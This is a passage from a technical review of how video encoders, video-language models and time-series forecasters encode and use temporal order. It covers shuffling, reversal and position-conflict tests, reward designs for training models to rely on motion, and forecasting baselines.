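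Each frozen clip repeated the first, middle or last frame of a normal clip. The average cosine similarity between the representations of the frozen and normal clips was 0.863 for VideoPrism, 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2. VideoPrism's accuracy on frozen clips was still close to chance, which is another reason not to treat its high cosines as a sign that it kept the useful information.

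The September version adds a planning test, in which a simulated robot arm has to open a drawer or close a door. A small network first learns from expert demonstrations how each action changes the encoder's representation. A planner then uses this network to predict the results of 100 short action sequences, keeps the ten that come closest to a target view, and searches again around those. The target views come from an expert's run, which makes the task easier than planning towards a single final goal. The test also includes views degraded by noise, snow or missing patches, and a new task, opening a window.

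| Encoder | Success, clear view | Success, degraded view | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 22.2% | 85.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

To check that planning relied on learned dynamics, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the prediction network with an untrained one. With V-JEPA 2 and a clear view, successes at opening the drawer fell from 30 out of 30 attempts to none, while successes at closing the door fell only from 28 to 27. So with a clear view, closing the door didn't require predicting what would happen. It did require prediction in snow, where V-JEPA 2.1's successes fell from 28 to none.

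Alrasheed and colleagues argue that an encoder which represents the direction of time supports better predictions. The coherence score ranks the four encoders in the same order as the prediction network's error in locating the object five steps ahead. This is weak evidence with only four encoders, and the ranking doesn't hold for planning with degraded views, where V-JEPA 2.1 did better than V-JEPA 2 and VideoPrism did better than VideoMAEv2.

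The V-JEPA models may also perform better largely because they locate objects more accurately, which is static information. Given the true future representation, a simple decoder located the object to within about 8 or 9 mm for the V-JEPA models and 16 or 17 mm for VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. Predicting that representation five steps ahead raised the error by 10.5 mm for V-JEPA 2.1, but only 6.5 mm for VideoMAEv2 and 7.5 mm for VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2.1 still had a smaller total error than those two because it started from a better position estimate, not because its movements were easier to predict.

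### Encoding order and using it

When shuffling or reversing the input leaves accuracy unchanged, the model may not encode the order, or it may encode the order without its answer depending on it. Internal measures can distinguish these two cases when accuracy can't. V-JEPA 2.1 is an example of the second case. Its flip rate shows that it encodes the direction of many actions, yet shuffling didn't change the IntPhys2 score of Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe.

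The distinction also affects how a failure could be fixed. Changes to the later layers cannot recover order information that never reaches the representation. But if the information is present and doesn't affect the answer, a better classifier or an intervention in those layers might be enough, as the gains from adding the difference vector suggest.

A correlation or a distance can show that a network encodes order, but not that the network uses it. To show use, researchers have to change the part of the representation that encodes order and see how the answer changes. Of the studies here, only Shin and colleagues' subtraction test comes close to doing this. It doesn't show whether the model got the order from movement in the pixels or from the positions assigned to the frames. Distinguishing these sources requires probes and clips in which the two conflict.

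## Where does a video model read the order from?

Playing a clip backwards reverses the movement, but it also changes the order in which the frames reach the model and the position and timestamp each frame gets. The trained judges in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* fell below chance on reversed videos, which shows that they used order but doesn't show which of these cues they got it from. The temporal divergence score has the same limitation because it also compares forward and reversed videos.

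### Four sources of order

A video language model has a vision encoder, which turns frames into vectors called visual tokens, and a language model, which processes those tokens together with the question.

A language model with a causal mask can detect the order in which images arrive, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *VidLaDA* (2026) calculates that, among n tokens, the token in position j is visible to n − j + 1 of them. In a clip of four frames with one token each, the first frame is visible to all four and the last only to itself.

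Positional encoding is an explicit signal. The models in this section use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle per position is θ, a query q at position m and a key k at position n give the score

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · R((n − m)θ)k

where R(φ) is a rotation by φ. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two positions are and on which comes first. Qwen2.5-VL has separate position numbers for time, height and width, and the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the time number follows the clock instead of counting frames.

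Positions don't let a model easily look up a frame by its number. *ViKey* (2026) inserted a picture of a panda into a video, then gave a model the picture's frame number and asked it to describe that frame. The model mentioned a panda 12.4% of the time on average, and only 4.1% when the video had 64 frames.

Written timestamps are a third source. Qwen3-VL replaces the clock-based positions with a short text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that clock-based numbers became very large and sparse in long videos, and that learning them required costly training data at many frame rates. *TimeLens* (2025) compares several ways of giving a model the time of each frame and finds that text before each frame works best for locating events.

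Finally, a model can rely on the order in which events usually happen. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that described a candle as melting in a reversed clip where it grows back. They also rearranged the steps in cooking videos, blanked the videos or swapped in unrelated ones, then asked six models about the order of the steps. Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were the answer that fits the usual order, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. GPT-4o and the two other commercial models tested by Ahn and colleagues also tended to keep the usual order when the events were rearranged.

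### Order from causal attention

Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, disturbed the positions and the frames separately. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which received eight frames per video and merged them into four. They measured how each change affected the probability the model assigned to the right answer on TempCompass.

Reversing the time positions while leaving the frames in order lowered that probability by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the task format. Reversing the frames while letting each keep its original position lowered it by up to 15.5 points. Removing positional encoding from a single layer also made little difference, except in the first layer, where the drop reached 60 points. That drop seems to come from the text, because shuffling the question's positions in the first layer caused a drop of up to 53 points, while shuffling the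 video's positions there had almost no effect.

To find out how frame order affects the answer, Shi and colleagues blocked attention between parts of the input, five layers at a time. Preventing frames from attending to earlier frames lowered performance most around layer 10, and preventing the question from attending to the frames lowered it most around layer 15. Letting the question attend to only the last of the four frames lowered scores by less than 2 points on most tasks, whereas letting it attend to only the first lowered multiple-choice scores by more than 8 points.

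Shi and colleagues argue that each frame collects information from the frames before it, so the last frame ends up with a summary of the sequence, which then passes to the question. From layer 20 onwards, the model hardly needs the frames. When they discarded all the visual tokens at that layer, multiple-choice accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% with the tokens kept.

This path through the network suggests another explanation for a result from Sethuraman and colleagues. They trained linear probes to tell forward from reversed videos in the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe was 68% accurate at layer 9 but only 51% at layer 18, where chance is 50%. They conclude that expectations override the direction of time inside the language model. But in these layers their probe used only the last visual token, and by layer 18 the information may already have moved to the question tokens. Shin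 and colleagues found that forward and reversed videos differed most at this model's answer position at layer 20, so the model still had information about direction at that point.

The position tests also have a weakness. A small effect doesn't show that a model is unable to use its positions, because it may not need them while another source is intact. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports a parallel case with still images. Mirroring the language model's position numbers changed at most 2.5% of left-right answers, because the vision encoder has its own position code. After the experimenters removed that code from InternVL3-2B, the same mirroring flipped 20.5% of the few answers that still matched the picture.

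Shi and colleagues' main measure also cannot show whether the model follows the reversed images or the strange input merely confuses it, because either would make the right answer for the original video less likely.

### Which questions need order

Rahman addressed this second problem in July 2026, after working out which questions depend on order. Many of those questions came from *TempCompass*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *TempCompass* from 410 videos, many in pairs or triplets with the same content but different timing. They reversed some clips, joined others in both possible orders, and placed sped-up or slowed-down copies above or below the originals.

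Rahman's main comparison is between Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, two families of open-weight models. On the 1,580 multiple-choice questions in TempCompass, the average gains in percentage points were:

| Question type | Multi-frame gain, Molmo2 | Multi-frame gain, Qwen3-VL | Order gain, Molmo2 | Order gain, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How something changes | 46 | 52 | 37 | 37 |
| Order of events | 29 | 21 | 33 | 30 |
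| Direction | 17 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All questions | 22 | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The models need several frames to answer questions about speed, but the order of those frames hardly matters. Performance on action questions depends little on having several frames or on their order, and the models answer about half of these questions correctly from blank frames.

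Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL look almost the same in this table, and their total scores are also close. The 4B versions (about 4 billion parameters) score 72.8% and 71.0%, and the 8B versions score 73.7% and 74.3%. But when Rahman shuffled only the positions and left the images in order, Molmo2 lost nearly as much accuracy as it did from shuffled frames, while Qwen3-VL lost only 3 to 6 points.

### The conflict test

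Rahman's main test uses the same intervention as Shi and colleagues' frame reversal, but scores the answers differently. With the three-frame clip of an opening door, it works like this:

| Condition | Frames as they arrive | Their positions | Answer from the images | Answer from the positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | closed, ajar, open | 1, 2, 3 | opening | opening |
| Reversed | open, ajar, closed | 1, 2, 3 | closing | closing |
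| Conflict | open, ajar, closed | 3, 2, 1 | closing | opening |
| Mirror conflict | closed, ajar, open | 3, 2, 1 | opening | closing |

In the conflict condition, the model receives the frames in reverse order, but each frame keeps its position number from the forward video. The frames themselves are intact, and only the position numbers differ from those of an ordinary reversed video.

Rahman then compares each answer with two labels. E is the share of answers that fit the forward event, and F is the share that fit the reversed event. A high F means the model follows the images, while a high E means it follows the positions. A model that follows neither should spread its answers over the options, including any that fit neither event. The test needs questions whose answers change predictably when the event is reversed, such as TVBench's questions about moving objects. Those objects move diagonally,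 so the four options combine up or down with left or right, and reversal flips both directions.

The results on 232 of these questions, where guessing would get 25%, were:

| Model | Normal video, forward label | Reversed video, reversed label | Conflict, reversed label (F) | Conflict, forward label (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47% | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 79% | 65% | 5% |
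| Molmo2-4B | 70% | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 69% | 60% | 8% | 67% |

When the frames arrived in reverse order, Qwen3-VL mostly gave the direction that the images showed, while Molmo2 mostly gave the direction from the original video. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the forward label fell from 38% to 5%. Confusion can't explain that fall, because the model scored 65% on the reversed label. On two-option questions about a change from one scene to another, Qwen3-VL followed the images 69% of the time and Molmo2 followed the positions 85% to 88% of the time.

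Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL have similar total scores only on TempCompass. On TVBench, where these conflict results come from, Molmo2 averages about 65% and Qwen3-VL about 56%.

The second test uses TempCompass questions about how something changes. Molmo2-4B's accuracy on the forward label was 96.5% both with normal video and in the conflict, while Qwen3-VL-4B's fell from 94.4% to 57.6%. Many of these questions can be answered from one frame, which looks the same in either direction, so Rahman also looked at only the questions for which a model had needed several frames. On those, Molmo2-4B always gave the forward answer, Qwen3-VL-8B preferred the reversed answer by 24 points (confidence interval 1 to 45), and Qwen3-VL-4B had no clear preference. The evidence that Qwen3-VL follows the images is therefore weaker on TempCompass than on TVBench. The mirror conflict also supports the claim that it follows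 them, because Qwen3-VL kept most of its accuracy there while Molmo2 lost more than half.

### Reversed videos without a conflict

Molmo2 named the reversed direction in 60% to 65% of the ordinary reversed clips, so a failure to make sense of backwards video can't explain its forward answers. Its answer flipped when only the positions changed.

Qwen3-VL-8B did twice as well on reversed clips as on normal ones. Rahman attributes this to the clips, in which objects enter the scene and slow down. The 8B model seems to judge direction mainly from the last frames, and reversing a clip puts more of the movement there. Its accuracy on normal clips fell from 46% when most of the movement came late to 9% when nearly all of it came early, though the 9% figure is based on only 11 clips.

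The bias towards forward-running events, which Rahman found in six of the seven models, could also produce forward answers. A construction video played in reverse looks like a demolition, but models tend to say that the building is going up. On the 95 reversed clips in TempCompass, all seven models scored 19 to 33 points lower than on the originals. The bias is about equally strong in Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, so it can't explain why they answer differently in the conflict. It is also too weak to explain Molmo2's answers. The bias alone led to forward answers on about 30% of reversed clips, but in the conflict the 4B and 8B versions of Molmo2 gave forward answers 97% of the time.

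The effect of written timestamps is harder to separate from that of the images, because in the conflict the timestamps still count upwards from the first frame to arrive. They therefore agree with the images, and only the positions disagree. The timestamps are unlikely to be the main explanation for Qwen3-VL's behaviour, though, since reversing them alone lowered its TempCompass score by just 5 points in the 4B version and 2 points in the 8B version.

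Timestamps matter more when the images give no usable order. On shuffled clips of moving objects, Qwen3-VL-8B got 8.3% right. Giving each frame its original position barely changed the score (8.0%), but keeping each frame's original timestamp raised it to 34.1%, close to the 37.9% for normal video.

Rahman also reversed the frames and timestamps together and describes the result as free of conflict. But the timestamps then count down, so sorting the frames by timestamp recovers the forward video. Qwen3-VL-4B's reversed answers fell from 63% to 43% in this condition, which suggests that it uses the timestamps. The 8B version still gave the reversed answer 80% of the time.

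### Where the order appears inside the model

Rahman used activation patching to find where a model can recover from shuffled frames. The method saves the internal vectors from a run on the normal video and inserts them at chosen layers of a run on the shuffled one. Patching the input to the language model restored Molmo2's full accuracy. The same patch left Qwen3-VL about 1.5 points short, and patching the first three layers, where Qwen3-VL adds further features from the vision encoder, closed that gap.

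This recovery is expected, because patching at the input amounts to putting the frames back in order. Leaving the frames shuffled and correcting only their positions is more informative. Molmo2-8B's score on TempCompass then rose from 56.1% to 71.6%, close to its normal 73.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose only from 57.9% to 62.8%, below its normal 74.3%. As Rahman notes, patching can't settle the conflict between images and positions, because the network applies the positions again in every attention layer.

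Shuffling the vision encoder's output hurt Qwen3-VL's performance about as much as shuffling the frames themselves, so the encoder adds little information about order that remains after its output is shuffled. The model mainly follows the order in which the encoded frames reach the language model, which is not the same as perceiving movement.

A linear probe for frame order predicts each frame's number from the model's internal vectors. In Qwen3-VL-4B, its accuracy was 27% at layer 3 and 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% for guessing. When Rahman reversed the positions but left the images in order, accuracy at layer 20 was only 18%. Rahman concludes that the middle layers build the representation of order from the positions, and that reversing the positions prevents this.

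The probe's low score could also occur if the representation was reversed rather than missing, because a probe that read the reversed positions correctly would number the frames backwards and score near chance. In either case, reversing the positions lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's TempCompass accuracy only from 71.0% to 64.8%, so most of its answers must rely on something this probe doesn't measure.

### How far the causal-attention account reaches

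Shi and colleagues tested only models with causal attention. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that their model's visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions. Because an early frame can use information from a later one, the mask no longer indicates which frame came first, and the positions become much more important. The 4B and 8B versions of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL all use Qwen3 language models, so the difference between the two families must come from how their designers added vision and trained the result.

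Molmo2 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that video language models in general get order from causal attention. It doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues' measurements on Qwen2.5-VL, which resemble Rahman's on Qwen3-VL.

Causal attention doesn't guarantee that a model follows the images either. Rahman also tested PerceptionLM, which has causal attention but, like Molmo2, gives each token a single position number instead of separate ones for time, height and width. In the conflict on TempCompass, its two versions gave the forward answer 71% to 72% of the time and the reversed answer 19% to 22%. Attention type and positional encoding may both matter, but the three families also differ in their training, and only Molmo2 has attention in both directions, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes.

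Because of this difference, the two kinds of model are vulnerable to different faults. If software delivered frames out of order but kept their original positions, Molmo2's performance would drop little and Qwen3-VL's would drop much more. If the frames arrived in order but with scrambled positions, Molmo2's performance would drop more.

The conflict is artificial, so its results don't predict how often such faults occur on ordinary video. It is also useful only where a model can understand reversed content. Qwen3-VL scored 55% to 57% on reversed videos when asked which of two actions came first or last, so its answers to those questions in the conflict provide almost no evidence.

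All seven models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may rely on the sources to different degrees. Rahman's method requires changing the position numbers inside the network, so it would work on any larger model with open weights, but outsiders can't use it on commercial models such as Gemini.

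## Can training make a model rely on motion and order?

Ordinary training rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. In supervised training, the loss on a question is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the pool in a swimming clip already raises p to 98%, the loss is only 0.02, and learning the swimmer's movement can't reduce it by more than that. If the pool raised p to only 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and learning the movement could reduce it much more.

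Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. The methods below build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model samples a group of responses to a question and each response earns a reward r. Its advantage is

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a static cue lets the model get every response right, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing about movement from that question.

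In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 synthetic clips, always with the frames in order, and varied only the questions. Training on questions that unordered frames can answer, such as how many balls there are, raised accuracy on TOMATO, a benchmark about fine motion, by 1.3 points. Training on questions that need order, such as whether a ball speeds up or slows down, raised it by 21.7 points.

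*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* reports on training models with rewards for correct answers about synthetic collisions. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 4.8 points with ordered frames and by 10.5 points with no frames. Across the paper's models and tests, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the gain from frame order included zero, though half were more than 10 points wide.

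The V-JEPA comparison suggests that the pretraining objective matters too, but the methods here start from a finished model and train it further.

### Rewarding answers that differ under reversal

Xue and colleagues sample eight responses oᵢ to the normal video and take the model's likeliest response õ to the reversed one. If o\* is the reference answer, each response to the normal video earns

rᵢ = sim(oᵢ, o\*) + α × [1 − sim(oᵢ, õ)]

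where sim measures similarity from 0 to 1, and α is normally 0.5. Another language model judges the similarity of captions and open answers. In one example, the response to the reversed video describes someone picking up cheese. A caption of the normal video about placing cheese on a table scores 0.8 on the bracketed term, while a vaguer one about arranging cheese scores 0.6.

Many questions have the same answer whether the video plays forward or backward, so α drops to zero, turning off the reward, when the model's answer to the reversed video (õ) is too similar to the answer for the forward video (o\*). But the two answers can also match because the model is wrong about the reversed video. If it answers that a door is "opening" in both directions, α still drops to zero, even though the question depends on order.

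The table shows accuracy before and after training, in per cent, on three benchmarks that Xue and colleagues did not build. Vinoground's group score requires the model to match both captions and both videos correctly.

| Model | TVBench | TempCompass | Vinoground, group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.9 → 49.9 | 69.6 → 70.7 | 14.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.6 → 51.5 | 72.3 → 74.8 | 14.4 → 20.0 |
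| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.7 → 56.2 | 73.8 → 75.5 | 16.4 → 27.2 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 44.3 | 16.7 |

Most gains are small. On AoTBench, Xue and colleagues' own benchmark, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 56.2% to 60.7%, but only to 58.3% when the reversal term was applied to every question. Training without the term lowered the score to 55.6%, so the term does contribute.

### Subtracting the score on shuffled video

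*Video-R1* (2025) introduced a bonus for right answers when a model does better on ordered frames than on shuffled ones. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*, turned the comparison into a subtraction:

calibrated reward = r(y) − r(ŷ)

Here y is one of eight sampled responses to the ordered video, and ŷ is the model's most likely response to a shuffled copy. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, plus a small reward for correct formatting, which the example below omits.

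Suppose a batch has two questions, each with four responses, three right and one wrong. The first question asks whether a door is opening or closing, and the model gets it wrong when the frames are shuffled. The second asks what colour the door is, and the model still gets it right when the frames are shuffled.

| Response | r(y) | r(ŷ) | Calibrated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, right (three) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.13 |
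| Movement, wrong (one) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Colour, right (three) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Colour, wrong (one) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.89 |

The advantages use the mean (0.25) and standard deviation (0.66) of all eight rewards, because subtracting each group's own mean, as GRPO usually does, would cancel r(ŷ) exactly.

A right answer about colour gets no credit, and its advantage is even slightly negative. But training still pushes the model towards the right colour, because it pushes harder against the wrong one. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 75%. A small increase in the right answer's raw score then raises its log-probability at a rate of 0.25 and lowers the wrong answer's at a rate of 0.75. Weighting the advantages by these rates gives the total push towards the right answer:

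- movement: 3 × 1.13 × 0.25 + 0.38 × 0.75 = 1.13
- colour: −3 × 0.38 × 0.25 + 1.89 × 0.75 = 1.13

The two pushes are equal because subtracting the same number from the reward of every response to a question doesn't change the average direction of the update, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The subtraction can make training steadier, and details such as the adjustment for response length can give it other effects. Xu and colleagues intend it to favour questions that need order, but it doesn't do so directly.

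A model can also answer correctly on shuffled input by luck. A model that guesses would do so half the time on a two-option question, and the reward would then be computed as if the question didn't depend on order.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tested it on five benchmarks of first-person video (accuracies in per cent):

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GRPO with calibrated reward |
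|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema (filtered) | 20.4 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| EgoPlan | 22.2 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| EgoPlan 2 | 23.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| VLM4D | 37.1 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| EgoTempo | 31.6 | 40.0 | 45.2 |

The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) credits the shuffled comparison with raising EgoSchema accuracy from 20.4% to 49.7%, but that result is for a close variant. Plain GRPO accounts for most of the rise. The starting scores also depend on the set-up, since Xu and colleagues report 32.9% on EgoPlan for the untrained model in another comparison.

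The calibrated reward raised scores by 0.3 to 5.2 points over plain GRPO. Some or all of this gain may come from normalising over the whole batch, which the comparison changed at the same time. Xu and colleagues report no scores for the trained model on shuffled frames, so it is unclear whether training made it rely more on order. They tested only first-person video, so the effect on general accuracy is also unclear.

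### Training on the altered video too

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GRPO can also cancel a bonus. If every right answer in a group earns an extra 0.3, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 become 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 0, but the advantages stay at 0.58 and −1.73. This affects the *Video-R1* bonus and the reversal reward on two-option questions, where a right answer earns 1.5 and a wrong one 0. It doesn't generally affect the reversal reward on captions, because their similarity scores vary.

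*Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) addresses the problem by rewarding a response more when shuffling the frames around an event's start and end makes its reasoning less likely. Responses to the same video can therefore earn different bonuses.

Du and colleagues instead train the model on its responses to an altered video as well as the original. A language model first reads each question, its options and its answer, without the video, and decides whether playing the video backwards or flipping it left to right would change the answer. The video model then samples eight responses to each version. Leaving out a format reward, they earn

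- original video: c × (1 + 0.3 × b̄)
- altered video: 0.5 × b × (1 + 0.3 × c̄)

For a response to the original video, c is 1 if the response is right and 0 otherwise. For a response to the altered video, b is 1 if the response changes or stays the same as it should, and 0 otherwise. The averages over the eight responses are c̄ and b̄. If six responses to the original video have c = 1 and four responses to the altered video have b = 1, each of the six earns 1.15 and each of the four earns 0.61.

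To test the result, Du and colleagues built DyBench, which has 1,507 pairs of videos with the same scene and question but different answers. The pairs cover actions with an opposite, directions of movement, and two events in either order. The strict score counts a pair only if the model answers correctly for both videos. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the strict scores were:

| Input | Before training | After training |
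|---|---|---|
| Full video | 50.4% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled frames | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| One frame | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Guessing | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The trained model needs ordered frames for this test, since its score falls from 58.1% to 13.2% without them, but the untrained model needed them too. Training increased this reliance by 4.7 points, raising the order gain from 40.2 to 44.9 points.

The strict score rose by 10.7 points on actions with an opposite and 10.8 points on the order of events, but by only 1.6 points on direction of movement, from 18.2% to 19.8%. Training included flipped videos, but only 6% of its video questions depended on left and right.

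### Results on other benchmarks

Du and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with earlier methods on the same data. DyBench and TimeBlind use strict scores here, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | DyBench | TimeBlind | TempCompass | Video-MME | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 27.8 | 75.1 | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 52.4 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| *Video-R1* bonus | 54.5 | 32.5 | 75.4 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
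| Reversal reward | 52.2 | 29.3 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactual | 58.1 | 36.0 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

The counterfactual method's gains carry over to TimeBlind, which Du and colleagues did not build, without lowering general accuracy. But the method samples twice as many responses as plain GRPO. When Du and colleagues doubled plain GRPO's samples on the 4B model, it nearly matched the counterfactual method on TempCompass (74.0% against 74.2%) and beat it on MVBench (70.2% against 68.6%). The counterfactual method still led by 4.6 points on DyBench and 2.7 on TimeBlind. The TimeBlind lead is uncertain because Luan and colleagues found that the benchmark's 600 items contain only 280 different pairs of videos.

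This comparison may underrate the reversal reward, because Du and colleagues scored answers by exact match, while Xue and colleagues applied that reward to captions and open questions. Du and colleagues also tested the model that Xue and colleagues released, which was apparently built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 6.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DyBench, 2.3 points lower on TimeBlind, and within a point on Video-MME and MVBench.

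Further training can make a model much worse at answering questions about real videos. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* reports that training Qwen3-VL-8B only on synthetic collisions lowered its scores on two sets of such questions by 26.7 and 25.2 points. Mixing in real-video questions reduced the drops to 1.0 and 2.3 points. The synthetic labels were also flawed, because when several options were correct, the conversion kept only the last of them.

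### A different answer or the right one?

A model could learn to react to reversal without understanding the event. For questions whose answer should change, the counterfactual method rewards any answer to the altered video except the original one. A model that notices people walking backwards could therefore pick "none of the above", an option that Du and colleagues added during training, and get the same reward as a model that recognises the reversed action. Including questions whose answer should stay the same doesn't rule out this shortcut, because a model can usually tell from the wording which kind of question it is. The language model that sorted the questions never saw the videos, yet its labels matched human ones in 94% of a sample.

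The trained model probably learned more than how to detect backward playback. That skill doesn't help with DyBench's event-order pairs, where both videos run forwards and only the order of the two events differs. The counterfactual method scored 70.5% on these pairs, compared with 66.3% for plain GRPO. The extra training on altered videos may explain this modest 4.2-point gain.

The reversal reward is less open to this trick because training uses only responses to the normal video, and the reward also favors similarity to the reference answer. Still, training with it taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B little about the direction of time. The model's accuracy at identifying which of two clips ran backwards rose from 51.6% to 54.8% on one set, although its training included this task. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.6%.

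### Training questions that need order

Instead of changing the reward, Luan and colleagues make the training questions impossible to answer from unordered frames. Their condition is that the bag B must have the same distribution under two competing answers:

P(B | speeding up) = P(B | slowing down)

Playing a clip backwards keeps exactly the same frames and changes only their order. A clip of a door opening becomes one of a door closing, and any clip of a ball speeding up becomes one of a ball slowing down. A model can therefore lower its loss on these questions only by using the order of the frames.

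Luan and colleagues trained small add-on weights in the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. As a control, they repeated the training with shuffled clips. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the average over four motion benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points with ordered clips and changed by less than one point with shuffled clips. They chose the types of motion with those four benchmarks in mind, but did not use TimeBlind or Vinoground in the design. Qwen3.5-9B's strict score on TimeBlind rose from 25.0% to 42.7%, and its accuracy at choosing Vinoground captions rose from 76.2% to 83.9%.

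The trained model also relied more on order. On TOMATO, Qwen3.5-9B's order gain rose from 8.8 to 29.0 points. For questions whose answer has an opposite, the model chose that opposite on 54.5% of reversed clips, up from 19.9% before training.

Correcting for what a model can infer from unordered frames was less effective. On another synthetic dataset, a model trained on shuffled frames assigned the right answer an average probability of 82%. Luan and colleagues corrected for its predictions while training a new model on ordered frames. The new model gained 2.2 points on the four benchmarks, compared with 2.4 without the correction.

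The effects on general accuracy were mixed. MVBench scores changed by −1.4 to +2.6 points, while MotionBench scores fell slightly for every model. Qwen3.5-9B lost 8.7 points on MotionBench's questions about counting repetitions, but the shuffled control lost 7.8, so learning to use order probably didn't cause most of that loss. To limit such losses, Luan and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original answer probabilities on real videos. Without this training, the MotionBench loss grew to 8.8 points.

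The effect of training seems to depend on what a model already encodes. Before training, a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B's middle layers could tell speeding up from slowing down with 84% accuracy, but the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time. Training raised the model's accuracy to 90% and barely changed the middle layers, so the model mainly learned to use information it already encoded. In Molmo2-8B, the probe's accuracy on the video tokens rose from 61% before training to 86% afterwards, which suggests that this model had to learn a new representation of the motion.

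## Do models of forecasts, movement and event logs use order?

A model of exchange rates or positions often doesn't have to depend on order more than a video model does, even though its data has no scenery that could reveal the answer. Today's exchange rate, a pedestrian's current velocity or a single error message in a log can be enough for a good prediction, and baselines that use little else have beaten much larger models.

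### Shuffling the past of a forecast

A forecaster receives a window of past values and predicts the next ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared transformers built for long forecasts with a single linear layer. It predicts the value h steps ahead as a weighted sum of the L values in the window:

x̂(h) = w(h,1) x₁ + … + w(h,L) x_L

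Simple linear models of this kind beat the transformers on all nine of their datasets. Zeng and colleagues then shuffled the input on two of the datasets, or swapped the first half of the window with the second. One holds daily exchange rates. The other, ETTh1, holds hourly load and oil-temperature readings from electrical transformers (the grid equipment, which has nothing to do with the neural networks). The table gives the mean squared error for the next 96 steps, where lower is better:

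| Forecaster | Exchange rates, ordered | Shuffled | Halves swapped | ETTh1, ordered | Shuffled | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.169 | 0.395 | 0.824 | 0.431 |
| FEDformer | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.376 | 0.753 | 0.405 |
| Autoformer | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.455 | 0.838 | 0.458 |
| Informer | 0.952 | 1.004 | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

Across four forecast lengths, shuffling raised the error on ETTh1 by an average of 73% for FEDformer, 57% for Autoformer and 81% for the linear model. On exchange rates, it raised the linear model's error by an average of 27% and changed FEDformer's and Autoformer's by an average of no more than 0.1%.

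The exchange-rate result makes sense if the rates behave roughly like a random walk, in which each day adds an unpredictable step. The best forecast is then today's rate, and earlier rates don't improve it. If the daily steps have variance σ², this forecast has an expected squared error of hσ² after h days, or about 48σ² on average over 96 days. A forecaster that knows the last 96 rates but not their order can do no better than predict roughly their average, which adds about 32σ² to the error and makes it 1.67 times as large. One that mistakes the rate from 48 days ago for today's adds 48σ² and doubles the error. The linear model's error rose by a factor of 1.66 when the window was shuffled and 2.1 when its halves were swapped, so it had evidently learned to rely on the latest values.

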